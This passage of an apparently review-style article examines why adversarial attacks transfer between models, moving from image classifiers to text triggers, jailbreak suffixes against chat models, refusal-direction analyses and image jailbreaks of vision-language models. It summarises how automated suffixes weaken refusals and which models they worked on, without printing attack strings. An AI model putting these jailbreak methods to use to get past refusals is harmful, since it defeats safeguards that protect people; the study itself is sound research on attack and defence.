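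Nakkiran's attacks produced the chosen label on the source network 98.6 per cent of the time, almost as often as standard attacks (99.6 per cent). On a newly trained network that was not used to find the attacks, they produced it 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for standard attacks. When the budget was measured by the Euclidean norm, the rates on the new network were 1.7 per cent for Nakkiran's attacks and 82.5 per cent for standard ones.

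He then repeated the relabelling experiment, labelling each class as the next one in the list. Networks trained on his attacks scored between 2.5 and 2.8 per cent on ordinary test pictures, far below chance. They had learned the shifted labels, and scored over 70 per cent when the test labels were shifted in the same way. With standard attacks, the networks scored 23.7 or 33.2 per cent on the true labels, depending on the norm. These attacks therefore carried some predictive information, although under the maximum norm the networks scored higher on the shifted labels (40.4 per cent) than on the true ones. How much a network relies on non-robust features rather than visible ones evidently depends on how the attacks were made.

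Nakkiran's result supports the link between predictive features and transfer, although he presented it as a correction. His search would have removed anything the networks shared, even a quirk with no predictive value, and it turned out to remove the part that new networks could learn from. Engstrom and colleagues added his attacks to their comparison of learning and transfer and found that the attacks fitted the existing trend. They also said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

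Chance is an obvious source of the flaws that classifiers don't share. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* attributes decision boundaries to the data, the algorithm and chance. Where training examples are sparse, training may barely change a network's random starting weights, so the boundary there is partly accidental. The same study tested attacks on 100 networks that differed from the source only in their starting weights. The likelihood that an untargeted attack would transfer had an average standard deviation of 0.02 among perturbations of the same digit, but a standard deviation of 0.18 across all digits. So some digits seem to lie close to every network's boundary, while others don't.

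Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when its data contain no fragile patterns. His pictures were entirely black or white apart from slight pixel noise, and 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 on his pixel scale. A network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01, but one trained for only a single pass through the data was robust. The problem is artificial, but it shows that vulnerability doesn't always come from useful patterns in the data.

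### How close the boundaries are

An older explanation of transfer, which Wiyatno and colleagues summarise, is that attacks fill large continuous regions and different models learn similar functions. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured both in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). For each handwritten digit, they looked for perturbations at right angles to one another that all misled a source network. With two fully connected networks, they found an average of 44 such directions, of which 25 also misled the target. A random mixture of these directions misled the source in 99 per cent of cases and the target in 89 per cent. Convolutional networks shared far fewer directions, with about 15 found on the source and only two that transferred.

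One study compared the decision boundaries of three kinds of digit classifier, a neural network and two simpler models. For most pairs, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from a digit to either of them. This held in the directions that attacks use, in random directions, and in the direction towards a digit of another class. An attack that goes a little past one classifier's boundary will therefore usually cross the other's.

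Adversarial training moved the boundary only slightly in this experiment. In the direction of the attack, the source network's boundary was 1.64 away from the input on average. The gap between that boundary and the second network's was 0.32 when the second network was undefended and 0.63 after adversarial training. The attacks had a size of 5, more than enough to cross the second network's boundary in either case.

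This closeness, like the shared curvature that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found, needs explaining. Tramèr and colleagues came closer to a cause with a perturbation computed from the data alone. They took handwritten 3s and 7s, subtracted the average image of one digit from that of the other, and shifted every image by a fixed amount towards the other class. A person can still read the shifted digits easily, though some show a faint trace of the other numeral.

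An attacker who had never seen any of these classifiers could have fooled them all to some extent by knowing what the digits look like on average. Accuracy fell from 98.2 to 39 per cent for a linear classifier, from 99.3 to 51 per cent for a quadratic one, and from 99.3 to 43 per cent for a fully connected network. It fell less for a convolutional network, from 99.9 to 76 per cent. The researchers proved that such an attack will work when the classifier relies on the difference between the class averages and its internal features preserve that difference. The convolutional network didn't meet the second condition.

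They then made transfer fail by changing two central pixels in every picture, giving them values with opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. The sign of the product of the two values therefore identifies the digit perfectly. A quadratic classifier can use this cue because it can multiply pixel values, but a linear classifier can't.

Before the change, more than 60 per cent of attacks transferred between the two classifiers. Afterwards, both were still vulnerable, but to different attacks. Flipping the signs of the two pixels misled only the quadratic classifier, and the standard attack on the linear classifier no longer misled the quadratic one. Misleading both required combining the two perturbations. The classifiers had the same data and task, but that is not enough to guarantee a shared weakness, because both systems also have to rely on the same cue.

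### Features packed into overlapping directions

Two newer accounts attribute these weaknesses to how a network stores what it has learned. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, which requires giving them overlapping directions. Researchers call this superposition. It works well enough on ordinary inputs because few features are present at once, but an attacker can activate many features slightly so that their overlaps add up.

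Suppose a network stores seven classes in two dimensions, with their directions evenly spaced around a circle. Neighbouring directions are about 51 degrees apart, so one unit of evidence for a class also counts as 0.62 of a unit for each of its neighbours. The arithmetic is the same as for the two linear classifiers, but here the angle is between two features in one network.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Greater overlap between features generally went with greater vulnerability to attack, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In ResNet18, an ordinary image classifier, they could only measure overlap indirectly. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the classifier's representations using a small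 number of active features. The autoencoder was more accurate for robust classifiers, which suggests that their features overlap less. Strong attacks also raised the average number of active features in the classifier's last stage from 126 to 351.

Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They suggest that the relabelled pictures were useful for training because the perturbations combined many useful features that interfere with one another. They did not test this explanation directly. They also couldn't vary how much features overlap in a real network while keeping everything else the same, so the ResNet18 results don't show how much of the network's vulnerability comes from superposition.

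In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) addressed transfer more directly. They invented a task in which each input contains numerical evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the largest total. Because a formula determines the right answer, they could check whether an attack had changed the right answer. When they made networks represent the evidence in fewer dimensions than there were classes, the attacks they found closely matched those they had calculated from the resulting overlaps in the representation. When a network had one dimension for every class, they found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts.

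They then varied how the evidence for different classes occurred together. Within each condition, the networks had the same design and were trained on the same kind of data, but started from different random weights.

- When the evidence for each class varied independently, networks arranged the classes in unrelated ways and attacks transferred 5 per cent of the time.
- When the evidence for certain classes came in pairs, the rate was 33 per cent.
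- When a single cycle governed which classes tended to appear together, nearly all the networks arrived at the same arrangement and the rate was 98 per cent.

Networks tend to keep features that often occur together from interfering with each other, so strong correlations between features leave fewer ways to arrange them. Rotating the whole arrangement doesn't affect the attack, because only the angles between features matter. This may explain why networks with different weights can share a weakness, and why networks trained on the same data sometimes don't.

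The evidence from real pictures is more limited. Stevinson and colleagues trained image transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the answer. An attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten. In networks without a narrow layer, a common training penalty on large weights raised the correlation to 0.79 by making the networks use fewer dimensions. Networks from different runs also arranged their classes in similar ways. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary.

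Stevinson and colleagues' account can be combined with the one from Ilyas and colleagues, though the two disagree about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues attribute fragility to how the pattern appears in the data, whereas Stevinson and colleagues attribute it to how a network stores the feature. On their account, the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it separately and fragile in one that stores it in a direction that overlaps with other features.

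### Are the networks making a mistake?

If a perturbation adds a pattern that really does go with cats, a network that answers "cat" is less obviously malfunctioning. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon because people choose which changes to a picture ought not to matter. The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, builds on this idea by connecting it to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about which regularities we are entitled to project into the future.

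Goodman defined "grue" as green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, yet we expect future emeralds to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution gave us a sense of which properties are natural, because tracking them helped our ancestors survive. Buckner observes that this is a practical reason to trust the properties we notice. It doesn't show that properties we miss are useless for prediction, and a network might find some of them.

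The patterns could also be useful artefacts, rather than real properties or noise. A lens flare is produced by the camera, but it is a reliable sign of a bright light nearby. Buckner's other example is the Gibbs phenomenon, the ripples that appear beside a sharp jump when someone approximates a signal with a sum of smooth waves. Both can help with prediction, although scientists usually regard them as obstacles to understanding. Buckner argues that researchers need a theory of which patterns in deep learning are useful artefacts, and that testing on new data can't settle the question, because such artefacts also predict well on new data.

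So whether a network has made an error depends partly on what we want from it. For someone sorting photographs of pets, a dog with a faint cat-like pattern is still a dog, even if that pattern predicts cats well elsewhere. A scientist predicting how proteins fold may accept a pattern that people can't see, as long as it keeps giving correct predictions. Even then, relying on an artefact is risky, since a rule based on lens flares may fail when someone changes the camera.

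### What each account predicts for a mind trained on different data

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a mind trained on different data should share the weakness when its data contain the same fragile patterns, those patterns predict something it needs to know, and it can learn them. Different photographs of the same kinds of things may well contain the same patterns. This fits Mopuri and Garg's finding that universal adversarial patterns lost only part of their effect on networks trained on scenes. A mind would not share the weakness if its senses couldn't register the fragile patterns, or if those patterns were useless for the task it had learned.

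The flaws Nakkiran describes don't carry over even to a second network trained on the same data, so they should not carry over to a mind trained on different data. An attack that exploits such a flaw is no evidence about other minds, however reliably it works on the network it was made for.

The results of Tramèr and colleagues suggest a prediction that can be made without access to the other mind. If the average difference between classes is the same in both sets of data, and the other mind's internal features preserve that difference, then shifting an input along it should cause that mind to make some errors. If the new data contain a better cue that only one of the two can use, like the two special pixels, both may still be vulnerable, but not to the same attack.

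Under superposition, whether two minds share a weakness depends on which features occur together in their training data and how much room each mind has to store them. Two minds could learn from entirely different examples and still share a weakness if the same features tended to occur together in both sets and neither mind had room to store them separately. A mind with room to store every feature separately should not have this weakness, even if it learned from the same data as a vulnerable one.

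Superposition and non-robust features predict the most clearly different results in that last case. If fragile patterns in the data are the cause, extra room to represent features won't protect a mind that still relies on those patterns. The invented task used by Stevinson and colleagues can't show which explanation is right, because every piece of evidence in it helps determine the right answer, so it contains no fragile patterns for a network with more room to learn.

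## Text triggers and how far they carry between language models

Researchers developed most of these explanations by studying image classifiers. Language models offer a separate test because they learn from text, and most are trained to continue a passage rather than label a picture. An attacker can change pixel values imperceptibly, but readers can see any added word, so the perturbation budget for text limits the length of the addition. An added word can also change the text's meaning, in which case a different answer may be correct.

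### Short strings that mislead older text systems

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a short string $s$ that would make a system $f$ give one chosen answer $y^*$ when they joined it to almost any text $x$:

$$f(s \oplus x) = y^* \quad \text{for most } x.$$

Here $\oplus$ means joining the two texts end to end. They called such a string a trigger. It is the text counterpart of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' single pattern for photographs, except that a trigger has to produce a particular wrong answer.

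The simplest case was a classifier that labels film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. Three added words cut its accuracy on favourable reviews from 86.2 to 29.1 per cent, and three other words cut its accuracy on unfavourable ones from 86.6 to 23.6 per cent. The researchers had excluded opinion words, so the triggers did not simply turn good reviews into bad ones. Longer triggers lowered accuracy further, with one word cutting it to 46 per cent on favourable reviews and ten words to 13 per cent.

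The transfer results are clearest for natural language inference, in which a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Wallace and colleagues added a single word to the start of the second sentence. They chose the words using two classifiers, ESIM and DA, and kept a third, DA-ELMo, out of the search. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, over the five best words for each correct answer. Before the words were added, all three classifiers were between 80 and 91 per cent accurate.

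| Correct answer | ESIM (source) | DA (source) | DA-ELMo (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second sentence follows | 88.7 | 89.0 | 90.3 |
| Neither | 80.9 | 63.7 | 64.1 |
| Second sentence contradicts | 8.0 | 18.2 | 19.4 |

The third classifier, DA-ELMo, lost at least as much accuracy as DA, although the researchers hadn't used it to choose the words. But it had much in common with the other two. All three were trained on SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, and DA-ELMo has the same basic design as DA but represents words differently.

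Negation can't fully explain why the triggers worked. Some were negative words, which might really make a sentence contradict the one before it, but one of the five words in the first row is a sports noun that negates nothing, and it reduced all three classifiers' accuracy to less than 1 per cent.

A better explanation lies in how the data came about. The people who wrote the sentences for SNLI used certain words much more often in contradictions than elsewhere. Wallace and colleagues measured this with pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word $w$ and a label $y$ occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

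$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, y) = \log \frac{p(w, y)}{p(w)\,p(y)}.$$

The triggers tended to have very high scores for the label they produced. The researchers then skipped the trigger search and tried words with top scores for contradiction. Three of these words each cut DA's accuracy to below 4 per cent on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. An attacker could find the shared weakness from the training data alone, as with Tramèr and colleagues' handwritten digits.

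This account also fits the last row of the table. The researchers suspected that these classifiers predict "follows" when the two sentences have many words in common. One fixed word can't create that overlap for every pair, so it can't exploit this tendency.

Transfer was less consistent among systems that answer a question by picking a phrase out of a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues inserted a phrase surrounded by a trigger into each paragraph, and counted a success only when the system gave exactly that phrase as its answer. The triggers succeeded on 32 to 48 per cent of questions on the source system, depending on question type. On three other systems, the rate averaged 18 per cent and ranged from 4 to 50. The trigger for "why" questions worked more often on one of these systems (49.7 per cent) than on the source system (31.6 per cent).

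These systems, too, were all trained on the same collection of questions. Word associations explained less of the effect here, but the researchers found another shortcut. When they reduced every question to its question word, the source system still chose the planted phrase at least 96 per cent of the time. It evidently selected a phrase of the right type, such as a date for "when", and made little use of the rest of the question.

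Finally, Wallace and colleagues built a trigger that led the smallest version of GPT-2, a text generator from OpenAI, to write racist text. With the trigger, 63 per cent of samples from that version were explicitly racist, as were 58 per cent from a version about three times as large. Both versions come from OpenAI, so this shows only that a larger model of the same kind can have the same weakness. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that the models they attacked were trained on the same datasets, and left triggers that work across datasets to future research.

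### Suffixes that weaken refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with serious crimes. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. Until 2023, people wrote most jailbreaks by hand, by finding a persuasive way to phrase a request. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) found jailbreaks automatically. They used the gradients of open models to search for one string of text that made refusals less likely when added to the end of many different requests.

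Errors are easier to define here than in the earlier experiments, where an added word could change whether one sentence contradicted another. In this case the standard is the developer's rule about dangerous requests, and as Zou and colleagues point out, no text added to a harmful request should make it acceptable for the model to help.

The suffixes were universal on the models they were built for. A suffix found with 25 requests worked on 98 per cent of 100 new requests to Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and on 84 per cent of those to Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. (The 7B means about seven billion parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns.)

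To test transfer, the researchers built suffixes using two sizes of Vicuna, and another using both Vicuna and Guanaco, a second open family. They tried the suffixes on five commercial models with 388 new requests. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded.

| Target model | No suffix | Suffix from Vicuna | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
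| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 34.3 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0 | 31.7 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

The figures that people usually quote come from the last column, which counts a request as a success if any one of the suffixes worked on it, so they don't measure a single universal attack. Neither of the two columns for individual suffixes reaches 50 per cent. The figures for Google's PaLM 2 are also generous, because the researchers took eight responses to each request and counted a success if any of them complied.

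Even so, the effect is large compared with the first column, and it extended to models whose internals the researchers had never seen. It is less clear what the models had in common. The suffixes looked mostly like nonsense, but some contained fragments that read as instructions, including one for roughly the kind of response the search was meant to produce. Two models might both follow such an instruction because they understand English, not because they share an obscure flaw. That explanation doesn't apply to a universal pattern for photographs, which means nothing to the people who look at it.

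### Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT

Vicuna's developers trained it on people's conversations with ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. So a suffix built on Vicuna that worked on GPT-3.5 had transferred from an imitation to the original. Researchers studying image classifiers already knew that attacks transfer especially well between a model and a copy trained on its outputs. Zou and colleagues themselves suggested that Vicuna's training data might explain why the attacks worked so much more often on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

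This matters for the claim that separately trained systems share weaknesses, because the highest success rate in the table is on GPT-3.5, the target least independent of the source. PaLM 2 provides better evidence, since nobody has reported that Vicuna learned from it, and a suffix from Vicuna alone raised the attack's success rate on PaLM 2 from zero to 31.7 per cent. Zou and colleagues took such results as a hint that some transfer should be expected among language models trained on similar sources.

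The results for Anthropic's Claude are harder to interpret. Claude 1 resisted suffixes built on Vicuna alone but not the one built on both Vicuna and Guanaco, and Claude 2 resisted nearly everything. The researchers thought that a separate filter might have screened some requests before they reached the model. If so, the low figures understate how much the models themselves shared the weakness.

### A test on thirteen open models

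Commercial models are hard to study because outsiders don't know how developers trained them or what filters they added. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) therefore tested whether triggers transfer among 13 models that anyone can download and inspect.

They divided these models by how developers had taught them to refuse. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers, some of which may be refusals. In preference training, it learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Six of the 13 models had gone through preference training for safety: two sizes of Google's Gemma, two sizes of Llama 2, and two versions of Starling.

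Meade and colleagues used the same three groups of source models as Zou and colleagues, which were Vicuna-7B alone, both sizes of Vicuna, and Vicuna with Guanaco. They built three triggers for each group because a single run of the search might be lucky or unlucky. They then measured how much each trigger raised the share of 25 requests that a model answered harmfully, counting any decrease as zero.

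Some triggers transferred to Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat, neither of which had gone through preference training for safety. But the mean effect on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one version of Starling was exactly zero. Negative results counted as zero, so none of the triggers raised the rate on those models. The test was small, with each request worth four percentage points, but it would easily have detected a universal attack as strong as those in the previous table.

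The researchers next built triggers on the six preference-trained models themselves, singly and in pairs from the same family, and again found no consistent transfer. Triggers built on the 7B version of Llama 2 failed on the 13B version, and vice versa, although the two models come from the same developer and differ mainly in size.

Meade and colleagues partly replicated the original result. Using the original scoring method, they reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little on GPT-4, and they warned that OpenAI might have patched its models in the meantime. The scoring method may also explain some of the disagreement. The original method counted a response as a success if it contained no stock refusal phrases, whereas Meade and colleagues had a second model judge whether the response was harmful. A confused or irrelevant reply therefore counts as a success only under the original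 method.

The title of their paper can mislead, because it uses "universal" for attacks that work on every model. They disputed that triggers transfer between models, but they found that triggers often worked across many requests to a single model. On models that had learned to refuse through fine-tuning alone, triggers built with 25 requests also worked on new ones, including requests about hate speech and controversial topics that were quite unlike the originals.

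However, many of the triggers built on preference-trained models barely worked on those models, which weakens the evidence against transfer. On Llama-2-13B, the average effect of its own three triggers was 4 percentage points, and two of the three had no effect. A trigger that fails on its source provides little evidence about whether the target shares the source's weakness. Meade and colleagues also tried only one search method. They concluded that it doesn't reliably find transferable triggers for these models, and were careful not to claim that none exist.

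### Close relatives can have different weaknesses

Preference training does not always remove the shared weakness. GPT-3.5 had gone through preference training too, and triggers from Vicuna still worked on it. The obvious reason for this exception seems to be that Vicuna imitates ChatGPT, but another experiment by Meade and colleagues weakens that explanation.

Researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had not been trained as a chatbot, on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The resulting model was related to Llama-2-7B-Chat much as Vicuna was to ChatGPT, but more closely, because it and Llama-2-7B-Chat had started from the same weights. It refused about as reliably as Llama-2-7B-Chat, giving harmful answers to an average of 0.2 per cent of requests across five sets, compared with none for the original.

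The imitation was nevertheless much easier to attack. Triggers built for it began to work within the first few steps of the search, while those built for the original took longer and achieved less. The researchers also tried triggers from 21 sources, including the imitation, on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and even the best had almost no effect. So a model can learn another's refusals without becoming as resistant to attack, and attacks on an imitation don't always work on the original.

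In a recent example of the same kind, *Snare* (2026) reports almost no transfer in either direction between open models and versions of them with a defensive fine-tune, although a fine-tuned version keeps the architecture and most of what the original learned. Suffixes built on the original models did work on those models, so this is a fairer test than the one with Llama 2. But the fine-tune was meant to disrupt the search for such suffixes, and an ordinary fine-tune might have changed less.

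Common ancestry therefore doesn't guarantee that an attack on one language model will work on another, just as sharing data and a task didn't guarantee it for Tramèr and colleagues' classifiers.

All the models that Zou and Meade and their colleagues attacked are now old. In July 2026 the security nonprofit FAR.AI reported results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). A basic set of publicly known attacks produced jailbreaks for Gemini and Grok that worked on over three quarters of harmful requests in at least one field. The attacks produced no such jailbreaks for Claude or GPT.

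### Neighbour overlap and transfer

If ancestry and training method don't predict transfer well, it may be better to compare what two models have learned. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) makes this comparison for 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between half a billion and 70 billion parameters.

Two models' representations are hard to compare directly. One model may encode a sentence as a list of 2,000 numbers and another as a list of 8,000, and no number in the first list corresponds to any particular number in the second. Angell and colleagues instead compared which sentences each model places close together.

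1. They gave both models the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded how each model represented every instruction at a late stage of processing.
2. For each instruction, they listed the 100 others whose representations were nearest to it in the first model, and made a second list for the second model.
3. They counted the entries that appeared in both models' lists, and divided by the number that appeared in either.

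If $G$ is the set of all pairs of an instruction and one of its neighbours in the first model, and $G'$ is the same for the second, the similarity is

$$m = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}.$$

Suppose that for every instruction the two lists of 100 have 50 entries in common. Together they contain 150 different entries, so $m$ is 50/150, or about 0.33. Two unrelated models would share about one entry per instruction by chance, which gives an $m$ of about 0.005. The researchers rarely saw $m$ above 0.5, which corresponds to about 67 shared entries.

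The measure ignores the overall scale and rotation of a model's representations. All the instructions are harmless, so two models can't score highly just because their developers taught them to refuse the same things.

Angell and colleagues applied 33 known jailbreaking strategies, including role play and translation into less common languages, to each of 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 inputs. They collected ten responses from every model to every input, over two million in total, and had another model score each response from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. They measured an input's strength on the source model by its average score over the ten responses, and counted it as successful on the target model if at least one response scored 0.5 or higher.

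The researchers then tested how well an input's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target model. They measured transfer as the probability that a randomly chosen input that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen input that failed on the target. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction. Twenty models give 380 ordered pairs of source and target, and the researchers averaged the two directions for each pair of models.

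No pair of very similar models in the sample showed weak transfer. Transfer between dissimilar models varied widely, and was sometimes as strong as between similar ones. The relationship between similarity and transfer was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues took as a sign that it strengthens with scale. But only six models were that large, and three of them were versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters.

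Models from the same family tend to have similar training data and similar representations, so it is hard to say which accounts for the transfer. The researchers also chose to compare representations at a particular stage of processing because it predicted transfer best, which probably makes the relationship between similarity and transfer look somewhat stronger than it is.

Jailbreaks transferred more often between models after further training made the models more alike. The experiment covered only three pairs, but it is better evidence that similarity itself plays a part than a correlation would be. The researchers concluded that jailbreaks exploit something in how models represent text in general, and not only gaps in safety training.

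This seems to conflict with Meade and colleagues' finding that even the two sizes of Llama 2 did not share triggers, but the studies measured different things. Suppose 5,000 of the 10,329 inputs work on a source model and only 50 work on a target. If those 50 were the strongest on the source, the transfer score is a perfect 1, although 99 per cent of the attacks that worked on the source failed on the target. The score shows whether two models are most vulnerable to the same inputs, but it is a poor measure of how vulnerable either of them is. Angell and colleagues also counted the worst of ten responses, while Meade and colleagues took only one, so a model on which attacks rarely work could look vulnerable in Angell's study and safe in Meade's.

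Most of the 33 strategies were also readable text designed by people. It isn't surprising that two models with a similar grasp of language both respond to the same role play. A string of near-nonsense is a stricter test of whether they share a flaw, because its effect is more likely to depend on the details of a particular model.

### How a suffix moves a model away from refusing

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied how those strings affect a model internally. For each of four open models, they built 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model.

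Their main tool was the refusal direction, which other researchers had identified in several open models. It is the average representation of harmful requests minus the average representation of harmless ones:

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{a}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Tramèr and colleagues had made the same kind of subtraction with pixels instead of a model's own representations.

Ball and colleagues found three properties that went with success:

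- How strongly the request activates the refusal direction on its own. If $a$ is its representation, this is $a^\top v$.
- How far the suffix pushes the representation back along that direction. If $a_s$ is the representation with the suffix added, the push is $a^\top v - a_s^\top v$.
- How far the suffix moves the representation in directions at right angles to $v$.

The push had the largest effect. A one-standard-deviation increase in the push, roughly the difference between a typical suffix and a fairly strong one, multiplied the odds of success by about 4 to 35, depending on the model. When the researchers considered all three properties together, requests that strongly activated the refusal direction were harder to jailbreak on three of the four models. Sideways movement had a smaller effect, and on two models it made success less likely once the researchers had allowed for the push.

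A suffix built for one request worked only slightly better on requests with a similar meaning than on others. Similarity of meaning accounted for less than 5 per cent of the variation in success on every model, and for almost none on Vicuna. Some suffixes failed on the request they were built for but worked on others. This suggests that a successful suffix acts mainly on the model's tendency to refuse, which many requests trigger, and depends little on the request's subject.

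The push is more useful for explaining an attack's success than for predicting it. Measuring it requires running the model on the request with the suffix attached, and by then one could just read the answer. The push is also close to the outcome it is supposed to explain, since a model about to comply would be expected to show less activity along a refusal direction. The researchers tested one cause directly by rewording requests to activate the direction more or less strongly. Success changed as they predicted, but the correlations were only −0.08 and −0.18 on the two models they tried.

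Nearly all of this concerns universality, meaning transfer between requests on a single model. Ball and colleagues tested transfer between models on just one pair, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-3B. Suffixes from Llama worked better on Qwen than the reverse, and their success on Qwen again depended mainly on how far they pushed the model away from refusing and how strongly the request activated the refusal direction. So few suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama that no property had a detectable effect. If other pairs of models behave like Llama and Qwen, a suffix transfers when it also pushes the second model away from refusing, but it remains unclear why a string that looks like nonsense should push two different models the same way.

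## Attacks on internal representations, which seldom transfer

In 2024 two groups found that images that jailbreak one vision-language model, which takes pictures and text and answers in text, almost never jailbreak others. This was surprising because perturbed images often mislead several classifiers, and some text attacks work on several language models.

### Images that worked on one model only

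The larger study, *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine et al., 2024), examined more than 40 models. Most joined an image encoder to a language model through a projector, a small network that turns the encoder's output into vectors the language model can process. The researchers built images to attack 30 of these models, one model at a time. Every image worked across many harmful requests on the model it was built for, so the attacks were universal, but they had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or language model.

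Liu and colleagues had improved transfer between image classifiers by attacking four at once. Schaeffer and colleagues attacked eight vision-language models at once, and the resulting images worked on all eight but on no other model.

Attacks transferred partially between very closely related models. The researchers took four models that had started from identical weights in every part, and built an image to attack the one trained on the least data. A judge model scored how harmful and useful the answers were. With this image, the other three models' scores rose from about 15 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, while the model it was built to attack scored 87.5 per cent.

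Training the same model further was enough to weaken the attack. An image built against a model after one pass through its training data raised the score after three passes only from about 30 per cent to about 40. Images built against eight close relatives of a target worked well on it, unless its developers had first trained its projector separately. Schaeffer and colleagues had no measure of how close a relative must be for an image to transfer, and they did not claim that transferable images are impossible.

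In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) studied Meta's Chameleon models, which learn from pictures and text together from the start. Their best images produced harmful answers to 72.5 per cent of new requests on the model used to create them. On LLaVA, the images raised the rate only from 8.8 to 10 per cent, or one extra request out of 80, while the best text suffix raised it by 32.5 percentage points.

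That comparison slightly overstates text's advantage. Of the other two suffixes, one raised LLaVA's rate to 21.3 per cent and the other lowered it to 7.5. On a larger Chameleon model, which was more closely related to the source than LLaVA, none of the suffixes produced a rate above 6.3 per cent. One of the two kinds of image was also a poor test of transfer, because it failed even on the source model when that model processed images normally.

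A 2026 paper reports jailbreak images that do transfer between vision-language models, so the negative result is not final.

### The same function in different coordinates

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. Networks trained on similar data tend to give similar outputs for the same inputs, but they can arrange their internal representations quite differently. A change to the input can therefore affect two networks in the same way, even when making an identical change to their representations does not.

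They proved this for a simple case. Let a network compute

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x),$$

where $\phi(x)$ is its representation of the input $x$, a list of $H$ numbers, and $w$ is the list of weights that turns the representation into a score. Now construct a second network with an invertible matrix $Q$, using the representation $\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $\tilde w = Q^\top w$. The two changes cancel:

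$$\tilde f(x) = (Q^\top w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w\cdot\phi(x) = f(x).$$

The two networks give the same score for every input, including inputs an attacker has altered, so an attack on the input harms both equally.

Suppose instead that the attacker adds a vector $\delta$ directly to the representation. The first network's score changes by $w\cdot\delta$, and the second's changes by

$$\tilde w\cdot\delta = w\cdot(Q\delta).$$

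The harm is equal only if $w\cdot(Q\delta) = w\cdot\delta$. This holds for every $\delta$ the attacker might choose only if $Q^\top w = w$, meaning that applying $Q$ to a representation doesn't change its dot product with $w$.

An attack on internal representations can fail to transfer even when two networks store the same numbers. For example, one network represents a picture as (2, 5) and takes the first number as its score. Another stores the numbers in the opposite order, as (5, 2), and takes the second number, so both scores are 2. Adding (−3, 0) to each representation lowers the first network's score to −1, but the second network's representation becomes (2, 2) and its score stays at 2.

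Gupta and colleagues then asked how much of an attack survives if $Q$ is a random rotation or reflection. For a given size, the most damaging $\delta$ points along $w$, so the share of the harm that carries over is

$$R = \frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\lVert w\rVert^2} = \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. Transfer again depends on a cosine, as it did for the two linear classifiers, and for a random $Q$ the cosine shrinks as $H$ grows:

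$$\mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}, \qquad \Pr(|R|\geq t)\leq 2\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(H-1)t^2\right).$$

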